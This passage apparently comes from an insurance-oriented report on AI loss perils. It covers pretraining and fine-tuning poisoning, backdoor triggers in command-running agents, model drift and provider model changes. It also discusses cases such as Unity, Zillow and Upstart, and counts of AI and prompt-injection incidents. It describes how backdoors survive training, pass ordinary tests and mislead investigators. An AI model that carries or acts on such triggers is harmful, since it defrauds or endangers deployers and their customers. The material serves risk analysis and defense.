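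Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor survived this second stage. When the trigger was a type of file path that could occur naturally on a victim's machine, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was an odd string that an attacker would have to plant, the largest agent's figure was 10.5%.

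These agents needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish models. A share of 0.1% amounted to roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, still ten times Souly's number, the attack with the odd string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. An underwriter therefore can't assume that 250 web pages are enough to take over a company's agent. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs because the attacks succeeded more often on larger models, but nobody has run the experiment on models as large as commercial ones, which have far more than 4 billion parameters.

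### General damage: the medical experiment

In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital, studied general damage by simulating an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used 2,000 fake articles to replace one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content from the resulting model rose by 4.8%. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. The researchers also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of medical facts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but nearly one in five of its alarms was false.

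The team attacked a copy of a public dataset, so the result does not show that anyone has corrupted a commercial model or could get the same articles past a provider's filters. An insurer also cannot derive an injury rate from a 4.8% rise in harmful text, because that rate would depend on how many patients or doctors saw the text and acted on it.

Later training may remove much of this kind of damage. Graf and colleagues poisoned small models to favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault, a bias a real company might pay for. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, their largest model preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary training as an assistant, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Larger models generally kept less of the bias, whereas in Hu's experiment they kept more of the backdoor.

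One likely reason is that clean data counteracts a general bias, because it contains plenty of ordinary questions with sensible answers. But it contains nothing about the attacker's trigger, so it doesn't correct what the model learned about that. If this is right, backdoors deserve more attention from underwriters than general damage does, at least when the poison enters through the web.

Fine-tuning gives an attacker more influence. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, where they gave patients' notes to a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked it for advice. The model recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after fine-tuning on clean examples, but in 20.4% after fine-tuning on poisoned ones. Recommendations of dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The model that discouraged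 vaccination still scored 78.9% on a set of medical exam questions, against 81.9% for its clean counterpart.

The attack used no trigger and needed a substantial number of poisoned examples, so someone who wanted to ruin Larkfield's agent for every customer this way would probably have to write a large part of its chats. Yang and colleagues also controlled the fine-tuning data themselves. Their result shows how badly a customer's own copy of GPT-4o can go wrong, but not whether an outsider could corrupt the version everybody else uses.

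### What Larkfield pays for

Suppose the fraudster shares the secret phrase with friends, and together they collect 30 false refunds a month, averaging $450 each. Larkfield finds out after eight months. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented.

| Cost | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| False refunds | $108,000 | Eight months at $13,500 a month |
| Investigation | $50,000 | Specialists who search the logs and four years of chats |
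| Withdrawal | $10,000 | Taking the agent offline and changing its passwords and keys |
| Interruption | $72,000 | Staff who answer 28,800 messages by hand over three weeks |
| Retraining | $45,000 | Checking the chats, training a new model and testing it |
| Claims by people harmed | $0 | |
| Total | $285,000 | |

Most of the retraining bill is for deciding which chats to trust, with computing time a small part. Deleting every chat that contains the known phrase would leave any second phrase in place. Restoring an earlier version of the model would be much cheaper, if Larkfield has one from before the fraudster's first message.

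Nobody can sue Larkfield in this case, because it paid only its own money to the fraudsters. But if a clinic's AI assistant recommended a dangerous drug combination, claims by injured patients could easily exceed everything else in the table.

If the rented foundation model is poisoned, Larkfield can't retrain it, but can switch to another provider or wait for a repaired version. Every other deployer of that model has the same problem at the same time. Graf and colleagues warn that the provider may have to train the model again from scratch.

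Published estimates of these costs are weak. John Farley of the insurance broker Gallagher estimates that retraining a large model costs thousands to millions of dollars and that an interruption lasts days to months. He gives no source for either range, and both are too wide to help set a premium.

Farley also writes that attackers can plant 15 million tokens of misinformation for under $1,000. He cites no source, but the figure probably comes from the *Nature Medicine* study, because AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence firm, lists the same sum among that study's findings. In any case, a victim's losses can't be estimated from what the attacker spends. Farley also writes that poisoning 0.001% of the training data can cut accuracy by up to 30%, and credits a 2025 review by Frank Hartle and two colleagues. This is hard to reconcile with the medical experiment, in which poisoning the same share of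 the data left test scores unchanged. Underwriters also have reason to be careful with Farley's "industry case studies". One describes a bank that missed millions of dollars in fraud after an attacker poisoned its detection system, but he doesn't name the bank or date the incident, and he labels the case a scenario.

### Late discovery and proof of cause

Latency is the time between the corruption of the data and its discovery. Larkfield's fraudster might plant the phrase in spring 2025, before a training run in June, and collect the first false refund in January 2026. Larkfield notices in September, about a year and a half after the first poisoned chat. By then it has probably renewed its insurance at least once, so the policy's rules on late discovery may determine which year's insurer pays, if any does. Latency also increases the loss. If Larkfield had noticed after two months of false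 refunds instead of eight, it would have saved $81,000.

Ordinary testing does little to shorten the gap. Hu's poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on normal tasks, and without the trigger they issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large changes in a model's weights, a possible warning sign. But a deployer can check for this only if it has the weights, and it rarely has them for a rented model.

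Once Larkfield suspects the phrase, it has a reasonable chance of proving the cause. It can test the phrase on the agent, then search the old chats for it. If a second copy of the model, trained without the suspect chats, doesn't respond to the phrase, those chats almost certainly caused the problem.

That still doesn't prove an attack. Honest customers with broken tables may have used the same words, and the model may have learned from them to associate those words with refunds. To show intent, Larkfield would have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or delivery address. An insurer that covers only deliberate corruption could reasonably ask for this evidence, and by then Larkfield may have deleted it.

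A victim may also blame the wrong kind of attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an article on health systems, warns that clinics can mistake a poisoned model for one under attack while in use. With a trigger like Hu's file path, the session log would show a normal request and an ordinary path, followed by a harmful command. An investigator would look for planted instructions, find none, and might well conclude that the agent had simply made a mistake.

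General damage is easy to confuse with model drift because both cause too many wrong answers. A poisoned model gives them from its first day, while a drifting model starts well and gets worse, so Larkfield can tell the two apart only if it measured the agent's accuracy at launch.

When a foundation model has been trained on poisoned data, only the provider can search the training data or afford to train a second copy of the model. The provider has little reason to hand over evidence that it sold a defective product.

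This uncertainty is another reason to limit what an agent can do, because such limits work whatever the cause. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they take effect and giving it as few permissions as possible.

### ByteDance and Unity

Neither these researchers nor Farley reports a financial loss from a confirmed malicious poisoning. Two real incidents come close, but neither clearly involves an outsider corrupting training data.

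In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that he had attacked the systems on which it trains its language models (Insurance Journal, 2024). ByteDance alleged that Tian tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. It said this disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business (TechNode, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported that posts on Chinese social media put the damage at up to $10 million, but the posts were anonymous and are not reliable enough for a loss estimate.

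The accused worked inside the company, and the allegation concerns code rather than data, so an insurer would probably treat the case as employee sabotage. The $1.1 million is the amount ByteDance asked the court to award, which may be more or less than the company lost.

Unity's loss was far larger. Unity makes software for building video games and also runs an advertising business, which uses a model called Audience Pinpointer to set its bid for each chance to show an advertisement. In 2022 Unity told investors that two problems would cost it about $110 million that year. A fault in its platform had made Pinpointer less accurate, and some training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer.

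Unity described this as bad data and did not call it an attack. It also gave one figure for both problems, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $110 million was due to the data. The case still indicates how large such losses can be, because bad training data costs a company money in much the same way whether or not someone corrupted it on purpose.

Most of the loss was missing revenue. Unity expected about $66 million of it (60%) in the second quarter of 2022, $33 million (30%) in the third and $11 million (10%) in the fourth. A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted by AppleInsider said the loss would outlast the fault because Unity had to retrain its models and win back advertisers who had moved their spending elsewhere, and because the engineers making the repairs had put off other projects that would have earned money. At its next results, Unity announced that it had dealt with the data problems,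 but it lowered its revenue forecast for the year to between $1.3 billion and $1.35 billion. StatementDog's transcript, *(U) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, shows that revenue was recovering more slowly than Unity had modelled, which the company blamed partly on the economy. An insurer covering lost income would have had to work out how much of that shortfall came from the bad data and how much from a weak advertising market.

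## How does model drift cost a company money?

A drifting model, unlike a poisoned one, starts out sound, so the size of the loss depends largely on how long the decline goes unnoticed.

### What changes when a model drifts

A model receives an input, x, for which the right answer is y. P(x) is how often each kind of input turns up, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be right for a given input. Training fits the model to both as they were when the data was collected. A later change in either can cause drift.

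Larkfield's mattresses changed the distribution of inputs, P(x), which engineers often call data drift. A shorter return period would have changed the probability of each outcome for a given input, P(y|x), which they often call concept drift.

New inputs do no harm if the model happens to handle them well. Harm is harder to avoid when P(y|x) changes, because the same inputs now lead to different outcomes and the model still predicts the old ones.

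Confusing data drift with concept drift could cause trouble in a policy. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024), an article favourable to Munich Re's cover, defines data drift as gradual change in the incoming data. But in its example, a fraud model gets worse because "the associations in the data change", which is concept drift. An insurer that copied only the definition might leave out concept drift, which is the more harmful kind.

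A deployer that rents its model can also lose accuracy when the provider changes the model. Larkfield's customers may then ask the same questions, with the same right answers, and get different replies. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) calls this behavioural drift. The usual definition of model drift does not include it, so a policy that covers only changes in the data would not pay for it, even though Larkfield could lose just as much.

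### A fraud filter that misses twice as much

Larkfield also has a model that checks online orders for stolen cards. As before, the figures are invented. Criminals attempt 2,000 frauds a month, averaging $500, and the filter misses 5% of them. Larkfield loses

2,000 × 5% × $500 = $50,000 a month.

Then the criminals start sending their orders to addresses near the cardholder's home, which the filter has learned to trust. The miss rate doubles to 10%, and the monthly loss doubles to $100,000. If nobody notices for six months, the extra loss is 6 × $50,000 = $300,000. The other $300,000 that Larkfield loses is the ordinary cost of an imperfect filter. An insured performance guarantee separates the two losses by setting the accuracy below which the insurer pays.

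Larkfield could overlook a doubled miss rate for months because it learns whether a past order was fraudulent, which engineers call the order's label, only when a cardholder reads a statement and disputes the payment. Suppose Larkfield waits three months for disputes to come in before it counts a month's fraud. If the miss rate doubles on 1 January, the January count is ready at the end of April, and a new model takes until the end of June to build and test.

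The full count, once it arrived, showed 200 missed frauds in January, far outside the range of about 80 to 120 a month that chance alone would normally produce. Larkfield could have acted sooner by counting only the disputes that arrive within a month and comparing that number with the same early count for previous months. It would then have seen the jump at the end of February, finished the repair by the end of April and held the extra loss to $200,000.

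Slight drift is harder to spot. If the miss rate rose to 5.5%, Larkfield would miss 110 frauds a month, which is within the normal monthly range. The drift would cost only an extra $5,000 a month, but Larkfield might need most of a year to distinguish it from chance.

A drifting filter may also refuse more honest customers. Larkfield then loses the profit on their orders and usually doesn't find out, because a refused customer buys the wardrobe elsewhere and nobody tells Larkfield that the order was honest. It could let through a small random sample of suspicious orders to see which are honest, but it would have to pay for the frauds among them. Without such a sample, neither Larkfield nor its insurer can reliably estimate this part of the loss.

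### What monitoring can miss

Since labels arrive late, companies also monitor inputs, which they have at once. One common statistic, the population stability index (PSI), comes from credit scoring. Larkfield sorts its orders into bands, compares each band's share now with its share in the training data, and adds up

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now ÷ share then).

| Order value | Share then | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
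|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| $200 to $1,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Over $1,000 | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | | | 0.322 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates little change and a PSI above 0.25 indicates a large change. Larkfield should therefore investigate, though it may find only that mattresses are selling well and the filter works as well as before.

PSI has a blind spot because its formula does not include y. The criminals changed their delivery addresses but not the value of their orders, so this PSI would have stayed at zero while the miss rate doubled. Tracking addresses as well would not help much. If frauds make up 1% of orders, even moving every one of them into a different band shifts the shares by only one percentage point, and the PSI in this example stays below 0.01.

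An average can also hide a fall in accuracy that affects only some cases. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for finding the subgroups in which a model has decayed most. If the filter's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% on one order in twenty, its overall accuracy would drop by only one percentage point, but the errors could still be expensive if those were Larkfield's largest orders.

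### How quickly models decay

*Temporal Generalization* (2025) cites studies from 2018, 2021 and 2024 in which models did worse on data collected after their training, and describes the effect as widespread, even in large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Recent measurements show that models decline at very different speeds.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) reports one of the steepest declines in model performance. Its classifier predicted engagement with questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The classifier's ROC-AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 within 52 weeks. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Retraining every quarter restored much of the lost performance.

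Retraining helped the fraud detectors in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) less. Over four successive periods, their F1, a score that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 24% to 30%. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher than the untouched one, but they declined too. The detectors were weak from the start, with the untouched model beginning at an F1 of only 0.27. Fraud also fell from 3.49% of cases to 3.13% between the second and third periods. Rarer fraud lowers F1 even if a detector is as good as before, but this probably explains only a small part of the decline.

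*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of processor and memory use in 16 data series and found no general, gradual decline in accuracy. Errors jumped in particular weeks on particular machines, and on at least one machine they fell again once the workload came to resemble the training data. An insurer would therefore be wrong to assume that these models lose accuracy steadily each month.

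A model may score badly in a given year because it is old or because that year's cases are hard. *Drift Happens* (2026) separates these causes by training models on data up to many different dates and testing each on later periods. Averaging the results by the number of periods since training gives a curve of accuracy against age. An underwriter could ask an applicant for a similar curve, which requires only the applicant's old data and some computing time.

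According to the American Bar Association's article, drift meets the test of chance because it is unanticipated by definition. The Stack Exchange classifier makes that doubtful. When a model reliably becomes useless within a year, its owner can expect the loss, and retraining is a maintenance cost, like servicing a van. The loss is a matter of chance when a model decays much faster than its history suggests.

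### When the provider changes the model

Larkfield's software reaches its rented model at a fixed web address, called an endpoint. According to *Test Before You Deploy*, providers change model weights, safety policies and the systems that run the models without changing the endpoint. The deployer may then see lower accuracy, more refusals of requests that used to work, or output in a format that its other software cannot read.

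Unreadable output is the easiest of these to notice and may be the cheapest. If the agent's replies stop working, staff have to answer about 1,370 messages a day by hand. At the $2.50 a message in the poisoning example, that costs Larkfield about $3,400 a day, but somebody will notice on the first morning. An update that makes the agent slightly too generous with refunds could go unnoticed for months.

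Faults at the provider can also go unnoticed. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, although they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, as Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Ordinary monitoring would not reveal such a fault, because an endpoint's uptime and speed can look healthy while the model behind it changes, as Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. They also found that the same model was more stable at some hosting companies than at others, so an underwriter should ask who hosts a model as well as which model it is.

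The best count of such changes comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each time, they asked for one token and recorded the probabilities the provider reported for the most likely tokens. A lasting shift in these average probabilities indicates that something has changed, even if the change is only one small step of extra training. The test costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

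Researchers found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints. At the six providers with the highest rates, an endpoint changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year. The test detects a change but not whether answers got better or worse, so these rates are not a loss frequency. They are also weak evidence about the best-known commercial models, because 34 of the 37 changes were on open-weight models, which any company can host, and the method works only where the provider reveals probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, revealed them.

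The 2026 method removes that last restriction. It searches for inputs where two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model is visible in the replies themselves. Larkfield could run such a test daily and re-check a sample of the agent's decisions whenever the test detects a change.

*Test Before You Deploy* recommends blocking a new version until it passes the deployer's own tests. This works if Larkfield can keep using the old version while it tests. If the provider silently changes the model behind the same endpoint, Larkfield has no separate version to block.

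The provider may eventually withdraw the old version, and Larkfield's fine-tuned copy with it. Larkfield would then have to train and test a replacement. If the provider gives a year's notice, this is a planned expense rather than an accident, but a sudden withdrawal looks much more like an insurable event. Either kind of withdrawal could affect many firms at once, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

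### Zillow's homes

People usually cite Zillow, an American property website, as an example of a large loss from a model that stopped working. From 2018, its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, which required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

| Cost | Amount |
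|---|---|
| Write-down of homes, third quarter of 2021 | $304 million |
| Further losses on homes expected in the fourth quarter | $240–265 million |
| Expected costs of closing the business | $175–230 million |

Zillow Group later reported that its losses on homes in the fourth quarter were lower than expected. Even so, the division that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, including running costs.

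The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow Group told investors on a call that it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on each home. It made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton added that the company could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more such events. He also cited too little capacity to process homes. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

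Investors who sued Zillow give a different account, summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from a federal court in Washington state. They allege that Zillow was missing its buying targets, so under a programme called Project Ketchup it raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8% above what its algorithm and pricing analysts indicated. They also allege that it squeezed its contractors until they refused jobs, leaving a backlog of unrenovated homes. The court's 2024 order, which let the investors sue as a class, adds the allegation that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the increases. No court has yet ruled on whether any of these allegations is true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date.

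Drift was at most part of the problem. House prices moved in ways that Zillow's models had not learned, but Zillow had updated its valuation model as recently as June 2021 to follow the market faster. A model can also value every house correctly today and still be wrong about the price in six months. "A bad forecast" therefore describes the failure better than "drift", and Zillow lost money because management bought thousands of homes based on that forecast.

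If the investors are right, management's share of the blame is much larger. The alleged increases of 4% to 8% are about as big as the 5% to 7% Zillow expected to lose on each home. An insurer covering the model would have needed to compare each sale price with the model's own estimate rather than with the price Zillow paid, which could include an increase that didn't come from the model.

### Upstart's loans

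Upstart runs an online lending marketplace, where its AI models assess borrowers for banks and other investors. In May 2025 it introduced Model 22. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) reports that the share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in the third quarter. Revenue from fees was about $259 million, roughly 6% below the company's internal expectations, which implies a shortfall of about $17 million. Higher interest income offset much of that. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported that Upstart's shares opened 14.8% lower the day after the earnings call.

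Upstart said the model had reacted to signs of rising risk in the economy by approving fewer people and charging slightly more. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, said the system was behaving as designed but had perhaps been "overresponsive" in this case. The technology chief, Paul Gu, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error, because even Upstart's large set of repayments is a small sample of the whole economy. He said the model was better than ever at telling good borrowers from bad, and that Upstart had since cut the measurement error by about half.

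On this account, the loss was close to the opposite of drift. A drifting model adjusts too slowly to changes in the world, whereas Upstart's adjusted so readily that it partly followed noise. Frequent retraining carries the same danger, since a model that relies on the last few weeks of data adapts quickly but has less evidence behind each adjustment. A policy that required monthly retraining to prevent drift could therefore cause some losses of this kind.

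Management also contributed to the result. Gu said Upstart had knowingly chosen to be a little more conservative earlier in the quarter. No one can prove the model was wrong, either, because a lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Larkfield has the same problem with the honest customers its filter refuses.

The shortfall also led to a third-party claim. In April 2026 a shareholder sued Upstart and some of its executives, alleging that they had overstated Model 22's accuracy and hidden its tendency to overreact. The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026) counted it as the eighth AI-related securities suit of the year. The article described the case as a surprise, because the expected risk for such a lender was approving too many weak borrowers.

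An older suit against Upstart is closer to a case of drift. In May 2022, investors alleged that the company had failed to disclose that its model could not properly account for how rising interest rates would affect loan sale prices, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lending Platform Upstart Hit With Investor Suit on Stock Drop* (2022). If so, a loan to the same borrower with the same income had changed in value to the banks and investors who fund the loans, which is a change in P(y|x).

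## What do incident and claims data show?

If the white text in the PDF causes 20,000 of Larkfield's customer records to leak, a newspaper might report it, a customer might sue, Larkfield might claim on its insurance, and the maker of the agent software might publish the flaw. Or Larkfield might fix the problem and tell only the people it has to. Researchers and insurers count AI failures from these kinds of record, and one event may appear in several of them or in none.

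| Kind of record | What one entry counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database | A harm or near-harm, usually one that made the news | Failures that nobody publicised |
| Lawsuit count | A complaint to a court | Disputes that end before anyone files, and most first-party losses |
| Insurer's claims file | A policyholder's request for payment | Uninsured losses and most losses below the retention |
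| Vulnerability database | A flaw in a product | Whether anyone used the flaw |
| Web scan | A piece of planted text | Whether an AI system read the text and obeyed it |

### How many entries concern the three perils

Most published counts of AI incidents draw on three public collections: the AI Incident Database (AIID), to which anyone can submit reports, the AIAAIC repository, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) says that all three rely on news coverage and warns that such data is not a full count of the problems companies fix privately.

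In March 2026 the AIID held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), so counting each report as an incident would give a total about four times too high. Incidents can also include near-harms. The $5,000 refund that Larkfield's cap blocked would qualify, although it cost nothing.

An underwriter also cannot rely on the databases' own labels to pick out the entries about deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) merges the three collections into 1,901 incidents and identifies the provider and deployer in each without relying on those labels. In one case, the AIID listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, the company whose AI system they had exploited.

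*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) has the most useful count of prompt injections. It catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents from 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Of these, 89 were demonstrated attacks, including 76 prompt injections, mostly by researchers testing products already on sale. Another 72 incidents came from real use, and only two of those were prompt injections. In 62 of the 72, there was no attacker. Typically, an agent mishandled something ordinary, such as a long inbox or an amount in the wrong unit. The most common harm in real use was lost data.

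Agents' own mistakes may really be that much more common than successful attacks, but part of the gap probably comes from who reports incidents publicly. A developer whose agent has deleted a database may well complain online, while a company whose customer records have been stolen is likely to call a lawyer before saying anything publicly.

Drift hardly appears in the public record. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts 133 AIID entries from May to November 2025 by cause. Misuse accounts for 81, unreliable output for 36 and supply-chain problems for seven, leaving nine for all other causes, including drift. The paper attributes this to drift often being an internal failure that companies don't disclose. Poisoning also goes unreported when nobody notices the backdoor.

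Vulnerability databases are much larger. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests this well-known ranking of security risks against 6,639 labelled records. Of these, 6,297 are software flaws from three public vulnerability databases, and only 342 are harms from AIAAIC. Most of the flaws in Willison's log never led to a known theft, so an underwriter who treated a vulnerability database as a loss history would be counting flaws as losses.

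Web scans have the same limitation. An example for poisoning is the count of 564 junk documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. A similar scan could count the hidden instructions attackers have left on public pages, but it would miss Larkfield's PDF, which arrived as an attachment.

None of these counts shows how many entries include a dollar figure. Trout and colleagues find that public databases lack the detail needed for pricing, and they want a better database to include estimated losses, among other fields.

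### Whether ordinary security would have helped

Cyber insurers already ask applicants about standard controls, such as a second login step and timely software updates. Erin Kenneally tested whether these controls would help against AI failures. She runs DLTASKOP, a company that aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

Kenneally classified 357 publicly reported incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the AIID and similar databases, by risk category and severity. She then judged whether any standard cyber control, if already in place, would plausibly have stopped each incident or materially reduced the harm. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, she found no such control in 329 cases (92%). In the other 28, a control would have helped in part, but the standard set would not have entirely prevented any of the incidents.

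This fits how prompt injection works. Larkfield's agent reads the PDF with a valid login, on up-to-date software, and there is no malware for a scanner to find. But 92% doesn't measure the share of deployers' losses that ordinary security fails to prevent, because public databases also contain many deepfakes, biased decisions and invented court citations, which login checks aren't meant to stop. The more of these a sample contains, the higher the percentage. Attacks that standard controls stopped rarely make the news, so the sample contains few of them.

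The study also covered only standard cyber controls. These do not include a daily limit on refunds, which would reduce Larkfield's losses. Kenneally's result is therefore a good reason to ask applicants different questions, but it is not evidence that AI failures are unpreventable. Her business would benefit if insurers asked those questions. She had also reached a similar conclusion before nearly all of the incidents happened. In *Artificial Insurance*, a position paper from April 2025, she argued that insurers' usual cover, controls and measurements did not fit AI risks.

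Hinton reports that harmful outputs were a small share of the incidents but a disproportionately large share of the most severe ones. The most common kind of incident may therefore not account for most of the money lost. He gives no total for financial losses and no separate figures for the three perils.

### Incidents per unit of use

A rising number of incidents may only mean that more people use AI. Road-safety analysts account for the same problem by dividing deaths by miles driven. Trout and colleagues tried to build a similar ratio for the most capable general-purpose models, using one index for incidents and another for usage, both set to 1 in 2023.

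The incident index averages four series: AIID entries about these models, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, which cover such things as banned accounts and reports of child-abuse material. The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT users, the number of Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens that models process, and companies' spending on models, which counts twice. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to

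3.77 ÷ 19.26 ≈ 0.196,

or about a fifth of the 2023 level. Trout and colleagues round the growth rates to 100% a year for incidents and 350% for usage, which means multiplying by 2 and by 4.5 each year. After two years that gives (2 ÷ 4.5)² ≈ 0.198, so the rounded rates agree with the reported fall of about 80%.

They then recalculated the ratio without each series in turn, and without each pair. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. With one series missing, the 2025 figure ranged from 11.2% to 30.9% of the 2023 level. The ratio rose sharply only in the version that left out both the AIID and the lawsuits. The rise is partly an artefact, because the two AI companies published little for 2023, but the AIID and the lawsuits are also the only series that record actual or alleged harm.

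These checks rule out dependence on a single source, but not an error that affects the main sources in the same direction. Suppose true incidents grew as fast as usage, about nineteenfold, while the share that anyone reported fell from 10% to 2% (both percentages are invented). Reported incidents would then rise a little less than fourfold, and the ratio would fall by 80% even though AI had become no safer. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents because AI failures are becoming too routine to interest journalists.

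One comparison uses only OpenAI's data. The company's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only about an eighth. The main index implies a fall of more than half in a typical year. OpenAI may also have got better at catching violations, in which case this ratio would understate the real improvement.

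Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that three yearly figures are too few to establish a statistical trend, that the incident index mixes harms with near-misses and allegations, that most of the usage comes from consumers, and that the ratio doesn't measure the size of losses. AIUC, which built the index, sells AI insurance, so it benefits if the risk looks manageable.

Even if the 80% fall is real, yearly premiums need not fall. If Larkfield's use of AI had grown as fast as the index, its expected number of losses per year would have nearly quadrupled. The index therefore supports tying premiums to usage more than it supports lowering them.

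### What the lawsuit counts include

Court filings are easier to verify than news reports, but totals still differ widely. In one count, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re worked with MIT and Testudo, which sells cover against AI litigation. They counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Filings rose 59% from 2023 to 2024 and 137% from 2024 to 2025. The report's headline figure of 978% growth since 2021 starts from a very low base.

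Trout and colleagues counted far fewer suits, 217 in all, of which 173 dated from 2023 to 2025. They took 415 entries from George Washington University's database of AI litigation, removed four duplicates, and used keywords to select suits about generative AI and similar systems. Elsewhere they cite about 800 suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% on the year before. Gallagher Re's growth rates imply that only about 350 of its 700 suits date from 2025. The two growth rates are so close that someone may have mistaken a running total of 800 for a single year's count.

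Few of these suits seem to concern the three perils. In Gallagher Re's count, patent claims make up 11.9%, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. The last group could include some suits over data leaked through prompt injection, but sorting suits by legal claim doesn't show the technical cause. The keyword filter also leaves out credit-scoring tools that have no generative component, so the count probably excludes the shareholder suits over Upstart's lending model, one of which is among the closest things to a lawsuit about drift.

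Much of the litigation also targets the companies that build models rather than those that deploy them. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers rarely appear. When an artist sues a model's developer over its training data, Larkfield's chance of being sued hardly changes.

Incidents and court cases also involve different kinds of problems. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares AIID categories with the written opinions of US federal judges. The category for safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems accounted for 261 incidents, or 26%, but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Drift would probably belong in that category. A model that makes poor decisions often harms only its owner, who has nobody to sue except perhaps a supplier.

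### What insurers have seen

Insurers know what they have paid, but often don't know whether AI contributed to the loss. In July 2026, *AI Risk*, by the large German insurer Allianz, described the number of confirmed AI losses as limited. It also described a "grey area" of cases in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

Allianz's business-insurance arm, Allianz Commercial, published a report on AI claims in November. On current claims data, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of loss (Allianz Commercial, 2026), although it came second in the company's 2026 ranking of business risks. Michael Daum, who heads the company's centre for AI claims, called the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". Allianz sells insurance and so has a reason to stress hidden risks, but it also admits that its own claims do not yet bear out the concern.

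The report sorts losses into four groups. The examples come from Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*.

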